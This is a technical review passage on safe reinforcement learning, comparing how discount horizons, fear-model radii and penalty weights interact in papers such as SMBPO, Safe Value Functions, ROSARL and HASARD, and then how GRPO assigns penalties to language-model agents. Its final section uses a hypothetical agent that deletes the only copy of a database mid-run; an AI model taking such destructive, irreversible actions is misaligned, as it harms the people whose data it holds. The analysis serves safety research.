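The idea comes from Jiang and colleagues, who studied agents that estimate a model of their environment from data and then compute the best policy for that model. With $n$ samples of each action in each state, they prove that the loss from planning this way is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

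$$\frac{\gamma-\gamma_{plan}}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma_{plan})}R_{max}+\frac{2R_{max}}{(1-\gamma_{plan})^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,|\Pi|}{\delta}}$$

Here $R_{max}$ is the highest reward per step, and $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The first term is the loss from neglecting the distant future, and it is zero when the two discounts are equal. The second term is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model, which rises with the planning discount and falls with more data.

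$|\Pi|$ counts the policies that could be best for some environment with the same rewards. With a planning discount of 0, only the policy that takes the highest immediate reward can be best (if there are no ties). With a discount close to 1, almost any policy could be. A high discount gives the agent more ways to fit chance patterns in its data, which is the usual cause of overfitting.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random problems with ten states, two actions and a true discount of 0.99. The agents learned from 5 to 50 runs of ten steps each. The best planning discount rose with the amount of data but on average stayed well below 0.99. Similarly, a planner that samples possible futures did best at an intermediate depth, which increased with the number of samples.

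They also chose the discount by testing candidates on held-out data, and this did nearly as well as the best fixed discount at every data size. They warn that a small held-out set can favour short-sighted policies.

Theorem 2 of Lipton and colleagues applies the same reasoning to an imperfect fear model. Their bound is easier to read with the shorthand $w=(1-\gamma)/(1-\gamma_{plan})$. With rewards between 0 and 1, the average loss per step is at most of the order of

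$$w\,\lambda\,\frac{VC+\ln(1/\delta)}{N}+(1-w)$$

The fraction is an upper limit on the fear model's error rate. It shrinks as the number of training samples $N$ grows, and it increases with the classifier's flexibility, measured by its VC dimension. If the task discount is 0.99, lowering the planning discount to 0.9 reduces $w$ from 1 to 0.1. The fear model's errors then count a tenth as much, but the second term, the bias from planning over too short a horizon, rises from 0 to 0.9. Under the bound, the agent could then lose 90% of the highest possible reward.

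Lipton and colleagues point out in their appendix that the whole expression is a weighted average of 1 and the penalty weight $\lambda$ times the fraction, so its minimum always lies at one end. If this product is below 1, the best planning discount is the task discount. If the product exceeded 1 and the fraction were the exact error, the best choice would be 0. They advise against 0 because the fraction is only an upper limit on the error, and they recommend no particular value below the task discount.

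The bound is too loose to use for calculating a setting. The proof contains a constant of 3,200, so guaranteeing an error rate of 1% for a classifier with a VC dimension of 100 would take more than 30 million samples. The proof also assumes that the samples reflect the states the agent visits, but the algorithm draws half of each batch from the danger buffer. An extension in the appendix adds a term for how much those visits change between updates, and this term also grows with the planning discount. The proof further assumes that rewards are never negative, and this assumption fails in the danger zone when the penalty weight is 40.

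The braking car shows why an intermediate discount can still be best. In the earlier example with a fear radius of 6, the real penalties for driving on at 26 m fell from $5.9\lambda$ to $1.2\lambda$ and $0.02\lambda$ as the task discount fell from 0.99 to 0.9 and 0.7. Suppose the fear model wrongly outputs a small value $f$ in every state the car would pass through after braking in time, which adds a total penalty of $\lambda f/(1-\gamma)$. Ignoring task reward, the car still brakes as long as $f$ is below 5.9% with a discount of 0.99, 12% with 0.9 and 0.6% with 0.7. The limit is highest at 0.9 because false alarms add up over too many steps at 0.99, while the real penalties almost vanish at 0.7.

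### Random look-ahead: λ-Reachability

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, avoid choosing one length for all updates. Like the discounted safety equation of Fisac and colleagues, their method learns a safety margin, but with the sign reversed, so a positive signal means a violation. The value of a state is the highest signal that will ever occur if the robot keeps following its policy. Each update has four steps:

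1. Pick a recorded state and draw a random number of steps $n$. After each step the look-ahead continues with probability $c$, so its average length is $1/(1-c)$.
2. Find the highest signal in that state and the $n-1$ states after it.
3. With probability $d^n$, where $d$ is slightly below 1, also consider the critic's estimate $n$ steps ahead and use it if it is higher. Otherwise ignore it.
4. Move the critic's estimate toward the result.

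The paper writes $c$ as λ, which is unrelated to the penalty weight, and $d$ as δ. With $c=0$, every update uses a one-step lookahead. As $c$ approaches 1, the method approaches learning from complete runs.

In the older equation, one discount controls both convergence and accuracy. Chen and colleagues use a separate number for each. Any $d$ below 1 ensures convergence, and accuracy improves as $c$ approaches 1.

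Each round multiplies the largest gap between two sets of estimates by at most the average of $d^n$. With both numbers at 0.99, this average is about 0.5, so four rounds guarantee a tenfold smaller error, while the discounted equation needs 229 rounds with a discount of 0.99.

The accuracy proof also shows that the estimate settles between the highest signal seen in an average look-ahead and the true value. Any remaining error therefore makes the estimate too low, so states look safer than they are.

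Chen and colleagues trained critics for a simulated humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, that could already walk. Its task was either to keep its balance, on flat ground or on slopes and stairs, or to avoid balls launched toward it. Random disturbances at the start of each run pushed it toward failure.

The main measure is *temporal recall*, which is the time from the critic's first warning to the first violation, divided by the time from the start of the run to that violation. A recall of 25% means the warning came three quarters of the way to the violation. The value error is the mean squared difference between the critic's estimate and the highest signal that followed. Each cell below gives the results for flat ground, rough ground and flying balls, in that order.

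| Method | Average look-ahead | Temporal recall (%) | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c=0.99$ | 100 steps | 99.98 / 97.92 / 99.40 | 0.09 / 0.08 / 0.13 |
| $c=0.95$ | 20 steps | 99.97 / 96.43 / 98.63 | 0.11 / 0.09 / 0.12 |
| $c=0.5$ | 2 steps | 56.52 / 52.40 / 44.80 | 0.71 / 0.27 / 0.16 |
| $c=0$ | 1 step | 26.39 / 21.97 / 23.85 | 1.00 / 0.39 / 0.18 |
| Discounted equation, 0.9 raised to 0.99 | 1 step | 22.05 / 21.94 / 22.61 | 1.04 / 0.40 / 0.18 |

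Most of the improvement comes from raising the average from 2 steps to 20. A catastrophe 13 steps ahead shows up directly in only one in 8,000 updates with $c=0.5$ (an average of 2 steps), but in 51% with $c=0.95$ (an average of 20) and 88% with $c=0.99$.

The baseline used one critic and the new method used two. This probably matters little, because the new method did almost as badly when it looked only one step ahead. A more important limit is that training lasted only 2,000 updates. The next-state estimates came from a slow copy of the network that moved 5% toward the latest version every 10 updates. By a rough calculation, one-step learning at that rate could carry a warning back about 10 steps in 2,000 updates. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that one-step learning is slow, but it doesn't show where longer training would have ended. The paper also lists only one random seed.

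Temporal recall also has a weakness, because a critic that raises the alarm on the first step of every run would score 100%. The paper's "false positive rate" would not detect this, since it counts dangerous states that the critic calls safe. The small errors in the value estimates are better evidence that the long look-ahead did not just produce constant alarms.

Chen and colleagues then applied critics trained in simulation to recordings of a real G1, made while they pushed it or threw balls at it. With flying balls, recall was 74% for $c=0.99$, 49% for $c=0.5$ and 14% for the baseline. But with pushes, $c=0.5$ did slightly better than $c=0.99$ (84% against 81%), and the baseline reached 62%. They suggest that a long look-ahead relies on predictable motion. A motion-capture system tracked the ball smoothly, while the robot's estimates of its own balance came from noisy sensors. The comparison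 with the baseline is less controlled here, because the new method was trained with extra terms that the baseline lacked.

They conclude that the average look-ahead should match the usual time to failure.

### Correcting biased danger estimates

Errors grow fastest when they are in the same direction, and learning can create such errors from ordinary noise. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) examines *cost critics*, which estimate the discounted sum of future safety costs. When an agent exceeds its safety limit, the algorithm favours actions with a low estimated cost. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 0.2, and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low. The lower of the two estimates then averages 0.15, which is 0.05 too low, even though the errors in the individual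 estimates average zero.

Bootstrapping passes this error back to earlier states. If every update adds an error of 0.05, the total can reach 0.17 with a discount of 0.7 and 5 with a discount of 0.99. A critic that uses the policy's own action instead of the one with the lowest estimated penalty has the same problem, because the algorithm trains the policy to choose actions with low estimates.

Gao and colleagues compared the cost estimates of two established algorithms with average costs over 1,000 runs and found the estimates consistently too low. Their own method, MICE, adds a cost to states that resemble unsafe states from recent experience, and adjusts its size according to whether the critic's estimates are too high or too low. This correction fades as training continues. It fades more slowly when the discount is near 1, which is useful because errors can grow the most then.

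In eight simulated tasks, MICE reduced violations and generally kept rewards at a similar level. Replacing its extra cost with a constant lowered the reward, and a constant of 5 caused more violations than a constant of 3. A constant raises the estimates for safe and dangerous actions alike, so it doesn't help the agent tell them apart.

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* makes its critic overestimate danger by raising the estimates for actions the current policy would take and lowering them for actions in the stored data. Actions the data do not cover therefore look risky at first.

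Overestimating danger by $\Delta$ lowers the paper's bound on failures by $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$, but each policy change raises it by an amount that grows roughly with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. If nothing else changes, lengthening the horizon by raising the discount from 0.9 to 0.99 requires about 11 times as much overestimation to offset the same policy change. The alternative is to change the policy more slowly.

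The safety threshold shrinks too, because the method multiplies it by $1-\gamma$. If the designer allows failures in 3% of runs and there have been none recently, the threshold is 0.003 with a discount of 0.9 and 0.0003 with 0.99. The critic's estimates would have to be extremely accurate for a threshold that small to be usable.

In simulated driving, pushing and walking tasks, this method cut failure rates by up to half compared with earlier safe-exploration methods. Even when the designer allowed no failures, agents still failed early in training because the critic was not yet accurate. Stricter limits also made agents learn the task more slowly.

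*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains four cost critics and computes each target from the higher of two randomly drawn estimates. This adds caution mainly where the critics disagree, because there it raises the cost estimate at every update. A long horizon lets these increases accumulate as well.

Other methods need a correction toward less caution. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the chance of reaching a goal safely. A fixed discount makes that estimate too low, and adding a compensation factor brought it closer to the true probability. Chen and colleagues take the lower of two danger estimates and start training with every state marked as safe, because their target uses the highest future signal and a single false alarm could otherwise spread back to all the states before it.

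## How penalty weight and horizon trade against each other

A penalty's effect on a decision depends on its size and on how many steps away it is. If a distant penalty is too weak to make the agent turn back, the designer can make it larger or bring it closer. In a deterministic world with exact value estimates, a short formula gives how much larger the penalty must be to offset each extra step. Noise and learning errors complicate this relationship.

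### The smallest penalty that prevents a crash

Thomas and colleagues calculated how large a penalty must be when the agent receives it only after the catastrophe. In their analysis, an agent that reaches a catastrophe state stays there forever and receives a reward of $-C$ at every step. Let $H$ be the number of steps from the fatal action, the one that makes the catastrophe unavoidable, to the catastrophe itself. The proof compares the best that can follow a fatal action with the worst that can follow a safe one:

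1. After a fatal action, the agent collects at most $r_{max}$ on each of $H$ steps and $-C$ on every later step. Its return is at most $\left[r_{max}(1-\gamma^H)-C\gamma^H\right]/(1-\gamma)$.
2. After a safe action, the agent can stay safe forever and collect at least $r_{min}$ per step. Its return is at least $r_{min}/(1-\gamma)$.
3. The safe action is always better if the return in step 1 is below the return in step 2.

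Solving for $C$ gives

$$C>\frac{r_{max}-r_{min}}{\gamma^{H}}-r_{max}$$

With rewards from 0 to 1, $C$ must exceed $1/\gamma^H-1$. The braking car can take about 25 steps to hit the obstacle after its last mistake, so $C$ must exceed 0.29 with a task discount of 0.99 and 12.9 with 0.9. (The paper uses $H^*$, which by its own definition starts one step after the fatal action. Adding that step raises the two values only to 0.30 and 14.5.)

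Designers more often apply a single penalty at the crash and end the run than penalize every step afterward. A reward of $-C$ at every step forever has a discounted total of $-C/(1-\gamma)$ at the moment of the crash, so the equivalent one-off penalties for the car are about 29 and 129. The next table shows how the one-off penalty grows with the delay.

| Steps from fatal action to catastrophe | Task discount 0.99 | Task discount 0.9 |
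|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 10.6 | 18.7 |
| 25 | 28.6 | 129 |
| 50 | 65 | 1,930 |
| 100 | 173 | 376,000 |

Without discounting, the penalty would only have to exceed $H$, the most reward the agent could collect on its way to the crash. Discounting raises the requirement because the penalty comes after all of those rewards and is discounted more heavily. With a discount of 0.9, every 22 extra steps multiply the required penalty by about ten. The agent's total discounted reward can never exceed 10 at that discount, so a penalty of 376,000 is vastly larger than anything it could earn from the task.

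The formula covers the worst case, in which the agent earns 1 on every step before the crash and nothing if it stays safe. Suppose instead that staying safe always earns at least 0.5 per step. With a discount of 0.99, the car then needs no penalty, because it already loses enough future reward by crashing. With a discount of 0.9, it still needs a penalty of about 60. Thomas and colleagues removed the "alive bonus", a constant reward for every step without a fall, from their test tasks because the agents would have learned some safety from it alone.

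### What an earlier warning saves

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) gives a corresponding threshold for a one-off penalty. For the car, it is 29.6 with a discount of 0.99 and 130.3 with a discount of 0.9. Both are exactly 1 higher than the values from the formula of Thomas and colleagues, because in *Safe Value Functions* the agent still collects a reward on the step when it fails.

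Massiani and colleagues also prove that any penalty above the threshold gives the agent the best of all safe policies. An agent that never fails never incurs the penalty, so its return is the same whether the penalty is 30 or 30,000. Widening a fear radius, by contrast, can reduce the agent's task reward, up to the limit in Lipton and colleagues' Theorem 1.

They recommend penalising the earlier of two states on the same path to an unavoidable failure, which bears directly on the fear horizon. The reduction in penalty weight is easy to calculate for the car if it collects a reward of 1 on each of the 25 steps before the crash and receives one penalty along the way.

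| When the penalty arrives | Required penalty, discount 0.99 | Required penalty, discount 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| With the fatal action | 22 | 9 |
| 12 steps later | 25 | 33 |
| 25 steps later, at the crash | 29 | 129 |

Moving the penalty from the crash to the fatal action reduces its required size by 93% with a discount of 0.9, but by only 22% with a discount of 0.99. An agent with exact estimates and a task discount of 0.99 could therefore get most of the benefit of an early warning from a slightly larger penalty. The main reasons to use an early warning are forgetting, approximation errors and slow propagation, which the formula leaves out.

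Raising the task discount also makes a later penalty count for more, but raising it too far can increase the penalty required. Massiani and colleagues give the example of a robot on a shelf that loses 1 point per second until it reaches the far end, a five-second drive away. If it drives off the near edge instead, it gains 1 point per second during a one-second fall and then breaks. Their formula uses a time constant instead of a discount, and a longer time constant corresponds to a higher discount. With a time constant of 0.25 seconds, a robot at the edge needs a penalty of at least 27, because the breakage at the end of the fall is heavily discounted. At 1.5 seconds, the required penalty drops to 4.2. With a very long time constant, it rises to almost 6, because nearly all the points lost on the drive to the far end then count.

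The task reward can matter as much as the discount. In a second example, a satellite must stay within a range of distances from the planet it orbits. Massiani and colleagues computed the required penalty for three reward functions, all with a discount of 0.6. If the only reward is for reaching a stable orbit, any penalty above zero is enough. If the satellite earns 1 whenever it is near the right distance, regardless of speed, the penalty must be 111, because it can collect rewards there even when it is already certain to crash or drift away. If it loses points for high speed and using its thruster, the penalty must be 136, because some safe states now look worse than states where failure is certain.

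### What noise changes

Both proofs assume that a fatal action makes failure certain and that a safe action allows the agent to stay safe forever. In a noisy world, an action usually changes only the probability of failure. Suppose a detour reduces the agent's reward by 1 point. If it lowers the chance of a crash from 100% to 0, any penalty above 1 makes it worthwhile. If it lowers the chance from 10% to 9%, the penalty must exceed 100.

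Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, build this effect into a formula for tasks without discounting. Their penalty has the size

$$(r_{max}-r_{min})\,\frac{D}{\kappa}$$

Here $D$ is the longest time, on average, that any policy can take to end a run from any state. The *controllability* $\kappa$ measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely. It is the smallest difference that switching between two policies can make to that chance, measured in the state where the difference is largest. In a deterministic task, $\kappa$ is meant to be 1, and it approaches 0 as noise takes over. (Read literally, the definition also gives 0 whenever two different policies are equally safe, so it would need to leave out such pairs.)

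The formula is better understood as giving a penalty that is large enough, though not always the smallest that works. Nangue Tasse and colleagues claim that it gives the exact minimum and that any smaller penalty leads to an unsafe policy, but in their own four-state example a smaller penalty worked at some noise levels. The formula also uses the length of the whole task, whereas the bound of Thomas and colleagues uses only the delay between the fatal action and the crash.

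Calculating $D$ and $\kappa$ requires knowing how every policy would turn out, so the algorithm estimates the penalty from experience. It tracks the highest and lowest values the agent has estimated for any state, and applies the difference between them as the penalty whenever the agent enters an unsafe state. Each failure can reduce the lowest value further, which increases the next penalty.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues compared fixed penalties with a learned one in Lava Gridworld, where an agent must walk around a wall to a goal without stepping into lava. The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 0.1 per step, and a random action replaces its chosen one on a quarter of its moves. They tried fixed penalties from 0 to 5 over 10,000 runs of the task and averaged the results over 70 repetitions. Small penalties produced unsafe policies that soon ended in the lava, while large ones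 took longer to learn from. The learned penalty gave a good balance between safety and learning speed.

They then varied the share of random moves. With no random moves, a relatively small learned penalty was enough to keep failures to a minimum. With more random moves, the algorithm learned a larger penalty and the agent took longer, safer routes, yet it still failed more often. The agent starts next to the lava, so no penalty can prevent a random first move into it.

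A penalty is also a poor way to hold risk at a chosen level. In an example by Massiani and colleagues, an agent chooses between a safe action that earns nothing and a fatal one that earns a small reward. The designer allows a little risk, and the best permitted policy takes the fatal action 10% of the time. The agent always takes the fatal action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every mixture of the two actions scores the same, so the penalty doesn't steer the agent toward the permitted 10%. Massiani and colleagues expect that when no policy is certain to avoid failure, penalising failure will make the agent give up reward that a limited-risk policy could have earned.

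In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension of their bound to noisy worlds. They call an action irrecoverable if it leaves at least a probability $p$ of catastrophe however well the agent acts afterwards. Let $q$ be the lowest probability that the catastrophe follows such an action within $H$ steps. Their formula for the penalty works only if $q\gamma^H$ is greater than $p$. They note that $q$ cannot exceed $p$, so the condition never holds with a discount below 1.

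In a noisy world, a larger penalty weight can't always make up for a horizon that is too short. Suppose the limit $p$ is 10%. One action has a 9% chance of causing a catastrophe on the next step, and another has a 10% chance of causing one 25 steps later. With a penalty of $P$ and a discount of 0.9, the expected penalties are $0.081P$ and $0.007P$. The agent chooses the riskier action because its catastrophe comes later, and increasing $P$ widens the gap between the two penalties. The agent still chooses the riskier action with a discount of 0.99. With 0.999, the expected penalties are $0.090P$ and $0.098P$, and it chooses the safer one.

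### Widening a window also raises the total

The size and timing of a one-off penalty can be changed separately, but widening a fear radius changes both. If the fear model works perfectly, an agent heading into a catastrophe receives a penalty equal to the penalty weight $\lambda$ in each of the last $k_r$ states before it and another at the catastrophe itself. Widening the radius from 5 to 20 at a fixed weight raises the total from $6\lambda$ to $21\lambda$ and also starts the penalties earlier. If the agent then avoids more catastrophes, either change could be responsible.

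To see how large the effect can be, suppose again that the car drives on at 26 m, then brakes fully and collides 21 steps after the mistake. The table gives the total penalty discounted back to the decision at 26 m.

| Fear radius | Penalty weight | Discounted total, task discount 0.99 | Discounted total, task discount 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 1 | 19.0 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 0.29 | 5.4 | 2.5 |

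At a fixed weight and a discount of 0.99, the wider radius makes the penalty almost four times as strong at the moment of decision. In the last row, the weight is lower, so the undiscounted total is 6 with either radius. The wider radius then makes the penalty only 8% stronger at a discount of 0.99, but still 2.6 times as strong at 0.9, because the earlier start matters more at the lower discount.

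A fair comparison of two radii must therefore hold the total penalty fixed. A stricter comparison would choose the weights so that the *discounted* totals at the point of no return are equal. An agent with exact estimates would then make the same decision under either radius, and any difference between the trained agents would come from how well they learn and remember. Real fear models don't output exactly 1 throughout the window, so the experimenter should add up the penalties on recorded crashes instead of multiplying the radius by the weight.

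The Cart-Pole runs of Lipton and colleagues don't meet this standard. The researchers don't report the penalty weight for either the short radius or the radius of 20. If the short radius was 5, as the fear model's outputs suggest, and the weight stayed the same, the total penalty was three and a half times as large at radius 20. The larger penalty may have contributed as much to the improvement as the earlier warning did.

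The same problem arises when a designer subtracts a safety critic's output from the reward at every step. On the way to an inevitable catastrophe, the critic's values add up to at most $1/(1-\gamma_s)$, which is 3.3 for a safety discount of 0.7 and 20 for 0.95. Raising the discount from 0.7 to 0.95 at a fixed weight therefore makes the warning start earlier and increases its maximum total about sixfold.

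### SMBPO: a penalty calculated from the horizon

*Safe model-based policy optimization* (SMBPO), the algorithm of Thomas and colleagues, sets the penalty and the horizon together. The agent learns a model of its environment and uses it to imagine short runs, some of which end in catastrophes that it has not yet experienced. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The agent acts in the real environment for one episode, and the algorithm adds the steps to its stored data.
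2. The algorithm retrains several neural networks to predict the next state and reward. Where the data are thin, the networks tend to disagree.
3. It takes the highest and lowest rewards seen so far and calculates $C$ from the bound, using a chosen horizon $H$.
4. Starting from stored real states, it imagines runs of $H$ steps and trains the Q-network and the policy on a mixture of 10% real and 90% imagined steps. A catastrophe state gets the value $-C/(1-\gamma)$.

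Ideally, $H$ should be at least as long as the longest possible delay before an unavoidable catastrophe. The designer usually doesn't know that delay, but Thomas and colleagues warn against choosing a large $H$ just to be safe, because of *compounding error*. The model uses each prediction as the input for the next one, so small mistakes grow. After enough steps, the imagined run can reach states unlike any in the data.

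A more cautious version of the algorithm has a proven safety guarantee. It values each action by the worst state in a set of possible next states predicted by the model, and the guarantee assumes that this set always includes the true next state. If at least one action has a value of $r_{min}/(1-\gamma)$ or more, the action with the highest value is safe. Using the worst case worked less well in experiments, probably because it made the agent too cautious to explore. The practical algorithm therefore averages over the networks' predictions instead, and the guarantee doesn't cover it.

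The tests used four simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged "cheetah", a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. A catastrophe meant the cheetah touching the ground with its head, or any of the other robots falling over. Over five random seeds, SMBPO earned rewards similar to or higher than those of several model-free safety methods, including SQRL and Recovery RL, with far fewer violations.

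The difference in horizon may explain part of this result. Thomas and colleagues tuned the safety discount and threshold for Recovery RL and then used the same values for the other model-free methods. When failure is certain, the chosen values give a horizon of 1 to 3 steps, and no available combination would have given more than 4. SMBPO used imagined rollouts of 10 steps. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of SMBPO's advantage comes from learning a model and how much from looking further ahead.

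The SMBPO paper tested horizons of 5 and 10 steps for its own algorithm, found that 10 worked slightly better, and used it throughout. But changing the horizon $H$ also changes the penalty $C$. With rewards from 0 to 1 and the paper's task discount of 0.99, going from 5 steps to 10 raises the equivalent one-off penalty from 5.2 to 10.6. Because the longer horizon came with about twice the penalty, the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

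Another experiment tested several values of the penalty $C$, each fixed by hand. Larger values led to substantially fewer violations but slower gains in reward. Ideally, a larger penalty doesn't reduce the fully trained agent's reward, but it slowed learning here because the agent didn't yet know which actions were safe and avoided useful ones along with the dangerous ones.

### Choosing the weight by hand

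Lipton and colleagues used very different weights in different games. In Adventure Seeker, the weight was 40 with a radius of 5, so the penalties for a fall could total 240. With a task discount of 0.99, a player can earn at most 100, so falling is always a bad choice. In the Atari games, the weight was 0.5 with the same radius, so the penalties for a lost life totaled at most 3. Deep Q-networks for Atari usually limit each reward to between −1 and 1. If Lipton and colleagues did the same, the total penalty for a death was no larger than the reward for three successful shots. This could be why the Seaquest agents scored more points while losing lives about as often as before.

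A large weight can also do harm early in training, before the fear model has learned anything. If an untrained fear model outputs about 0.5 for every state, then with a weight of 40 the player loses about 20 points per step, whether or not it is in danger. Lipton and colleagues found that training was more stable when they phased in large weights over many episodes, and they did this in all their experiments. In Adventure Seeker, the weight rose from 0 to 40 over the first 1,000 steps.

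Their pseudocode, however, phases in only the penalty for the catastrophe itself and applies the fear model's penalty at full weight from the start. Following it literally would be worse than having no phase-in. At first, the agent would lose about 20 points for each step it survived and almost nothing for dying, so it would learn to end each run as soon as possible. This is probably a misprint, but anyone implementing the method from the pseudocode should phase in both penalties.

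The effect of the weight alone is clearer in *HASARD* by Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025), a benchmark built on the video game *Doom*. The agent has to complete six first-person tasks without running up safety costs. In Remedy Rush it collects health items and avoids poison, in Volcanic Venture it gathers items on platforms above lava, and in Precipice Plunge it climbs down a cave without long falls. One method they tested subtracts the safety cost, multiplied by a fixed scale, from the reward. They tried four scales and kept the task discount at 0.99. Each cell shows the reward followed by the safety cost.

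| Cost scale | Remedy Rush | Volcanic Venture | Precipice Plunge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.9 / 50.5 | 128.6 / 92.2 | 609.7 / 408.4 |
| 0.5 | 57.0 / 23.1 | 42.3 / 19.1 | 441.6 / 399.1 |
| 1.0 | 18.3 / 6.0 | 25.9 / 6.0 | 196.9 / 2.3 |
| 2.0 | 0.0 / 0.03 | 17.6 / 2.1 | 203.5 / 1.2 |

In Remedy Rush, a penalty scale of 2 made the agent so cautious that it collected nothing. Only the weight had changed, but an observer might mistake this behavior for the effect of a fear horizon that is too long.

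In Precipice Plunge, the cost hardly fell between penalty scales of 0.1 and 0.5, then almost vanished at 1. The game's rules may explain this. The agent earns 0.05 for every unit of depth, and a fall of more than 96 units adds a cost of 0.1 for each unit beyond that. With a scale of 0.5, the penalty for each unit beyond 96 only cancels the reward, so a fall still brings a net gain from any height. With a scale of 1, any fall of more than 192 units brings a net loss, and climbing down becomes the better option. Testing only the two lower scales might have suggested that penalties don't work in this task.

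The trend within the sweep is more reliable than any single value, because the same paper's main results also use a scale of 1 but have noticeably different rewards and costs. The results may not carry over to rare catastrophes, since the agent can pick up poison or touch lava many times in a run.

### Weights that adjust themselves

Instead of choosing a weight, a designer can set a limit on the average safety cost and let the algorithm find the weight. The adjustable weight is called a *Lagrange multiplier*. After each round of training, the algorithm changes it in proportion to the gap between the measured cost and the limit:

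$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\{0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(\text{average cost}-\text{limit})\}$$

where $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment. The weight rises while the agent is too dangerous and falls while it is safer than necessary.

Tomilin and colleagues found that the standard version stayed close to the limits but often earned the lowest rewards, and that its constantly changing weight kept it from meeting the limits consistently. Some oscillation is to be expected if a small change in the weight can turn an agent that always takes a risk into one that never does, as in the example by Massiani and colleagues. A version called PPOPID, which also takes into account how long the cost has been over the limit and how quickly it is changing, did best overall on the benchmark. At the easiest level of Collateral Damage, where the agent must shoot enemies without harming bystanders, PPOPID earned a reward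 of 43.3 at a cost of 5.0, while the standard version earned 29.1 at a cost of 5.6.

Rare catastrophes are harder for this method because the cost carries little information. Suppose each crash has a cost of 1 and the designer allows one crash in 1,000 runs. If the agent crashes in 10% of runs and $\eta$ is 0.01, the value used in *HASARD*, the weight rises by about 0.001 per round. At that rate, it would take about 29,000 rounds to reach 29, the one-off penalty that the braking car might need. As the crash rate falls, the weight rises even more slowly. A larger $\eta$ speeds this up but makes the weight jump whenever a rare crash occurs.

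With a limit of zero, the weight can rise but never fall. The learned penalty of Nangue Tasse and colleagues behaves much the same, but it depends on the agent's value estimates instead of its crash rate. They compared it with two methods that enforce a cost limit, one of them using a Lagrange multiplier, and set both limits to zero. In the simulated task, a robot had to reach a goal without touching any hazards, and a collision ended the run. Over ten random seeds, the learned penalty led to far fewer failures than either method, but also to somewhat lower rewards.

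Setting the penalty weight automatically still leaves you to choose a horizon. If the car's task discount is 0.9 instead of 0.99, the multiplier may have to rise to 129 instead of 29. If noise makes the agent prefer a later catastrophe to a less likely one, a larger multiplier strengthens the wrong preference.

None of these experiments varied the horizon and the weight independently. Tomilin and colleagues changed the weight at a single discount, Thomas and colleagues let the penalty change with the horizon, and Lipton and colleagues changed the radius without reporting the weight. Massiani and colleagues came closest, with curves for the robot on the shelf that show how the required penalty depends on the time constant and the length of the fall. They calculated these curves from the formula, without training any agents. A direct test would train agents with every combination of several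 fear radii and total penalties, and record catastrophes and task reward.

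## Language-model agents: spreading a penalty over a long run of tool calls

A *language-model agent* is a program in which a language model writes text, including *tool calls* (instructions to search the web, run a command or edit a file). It has no ready-made step like one pass of the control loop in a robot or a game, so a fear horizon of 20 steps can cover one sentence of the agent's work or all of it, depending on what the designer counts as a step.

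### Tokens, messages and tool calls

The model writes one *token* at a time, usually a word or part of a word. A *message* is everything it writes before the environment replies, often some reasoning followed by one tool call. The message and the reply together make a *turn*. Some training methods treat each token as an action, and others treat each complete message as one (surveyed in Zhang, 2026, *From Reasoning to Agentic*).

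A discount of 0.99 per message is mild, but the same discount per token leaves only $0.99^{500}$, or 0.7%, of a penalty over a 500-token message. To match 0.99 per message, the discount per token would have to be about 0.99998.

Zhang cites a software-engineering setup in which whole runs averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. With a discount of 0.99 per turn, 53% of a final penalty reaches the first turn of such a run. With a discount of 0.9999 per token, only about two millionths of the penalty would reach the first token. A per-token discount also lets the agent shrink the discounted value of a coming penalty by writing more text before it arrives.

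Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Turn-PPO*, keep the discount at exactly 1 when each token is a step. They report that even a tiny reduction makes early tokens "effectively invisible" and makes training diverge.

The same applies to safety critics. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) treats each word choice as a decision and defines a discounted sum of future costs, much as a safety critic does for a robot. But with SQRL's default settings, which give a robot 6 steps of warning, a token-level agent would get 6 tokens of warning, which may not cover a single file path.

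### One score for the whole run

*Group-relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a widely used training method, has the agent attempt the same task several times. It gives each run $i$ a single score $R_i$ and compares that score with the rest of the group:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. Every token the agent wrote in run $i$ gets the same *advantage* $A_i$, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers that token's probability.

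Suppose an agent attempts a task eight times, with 20 tool calls each time. In one run it deletes the only copy of a database at call 12, and a test at call 20 reveals the loss. That run scores −1 and the others score 0. Every token in the bad run then gets an advantage of −2.65, so the first call is penalized as heavily as the deletion. Every token in the other runs gets +0.38.

This doesn't necessarily make the agent cautious from the first call. If all eight runs open with the same call and have the same length, the one push down and the seven pushes up on that call cancel. But if only the bad run happened to open by listing the files, training discourages that harmless call as strongly as the deletion. Training needs many more runs to distinguish the harmless call from the deletion.

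A penalty spread over the whole run also falls on calls made after the mistake. *ProAS* (2026) argues that unproductive late actions in a failed run are often unavoidable results of earlier ones. In one failed run of a simulated household task, suppressing each of four actions separately gave success rates of 24%, 16%, 10% and 0%. The higher an action's "future drift" score, the more its suppression raised the success rate. This is only one run, but it shows that some actions can contribute much more to a failure than others.

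Dividing by $\sigma$ also changes the effect of the penalty weight. In the database example, a penalty of 100 gives the same advantages as a penalty of 1, because $\sigma$ grows in proportion. If the safe runs also differ in task reward, the larger penalty shrinks the effect of those differences, so one point of task reward changes the advantage by only about 0.03 in that group.

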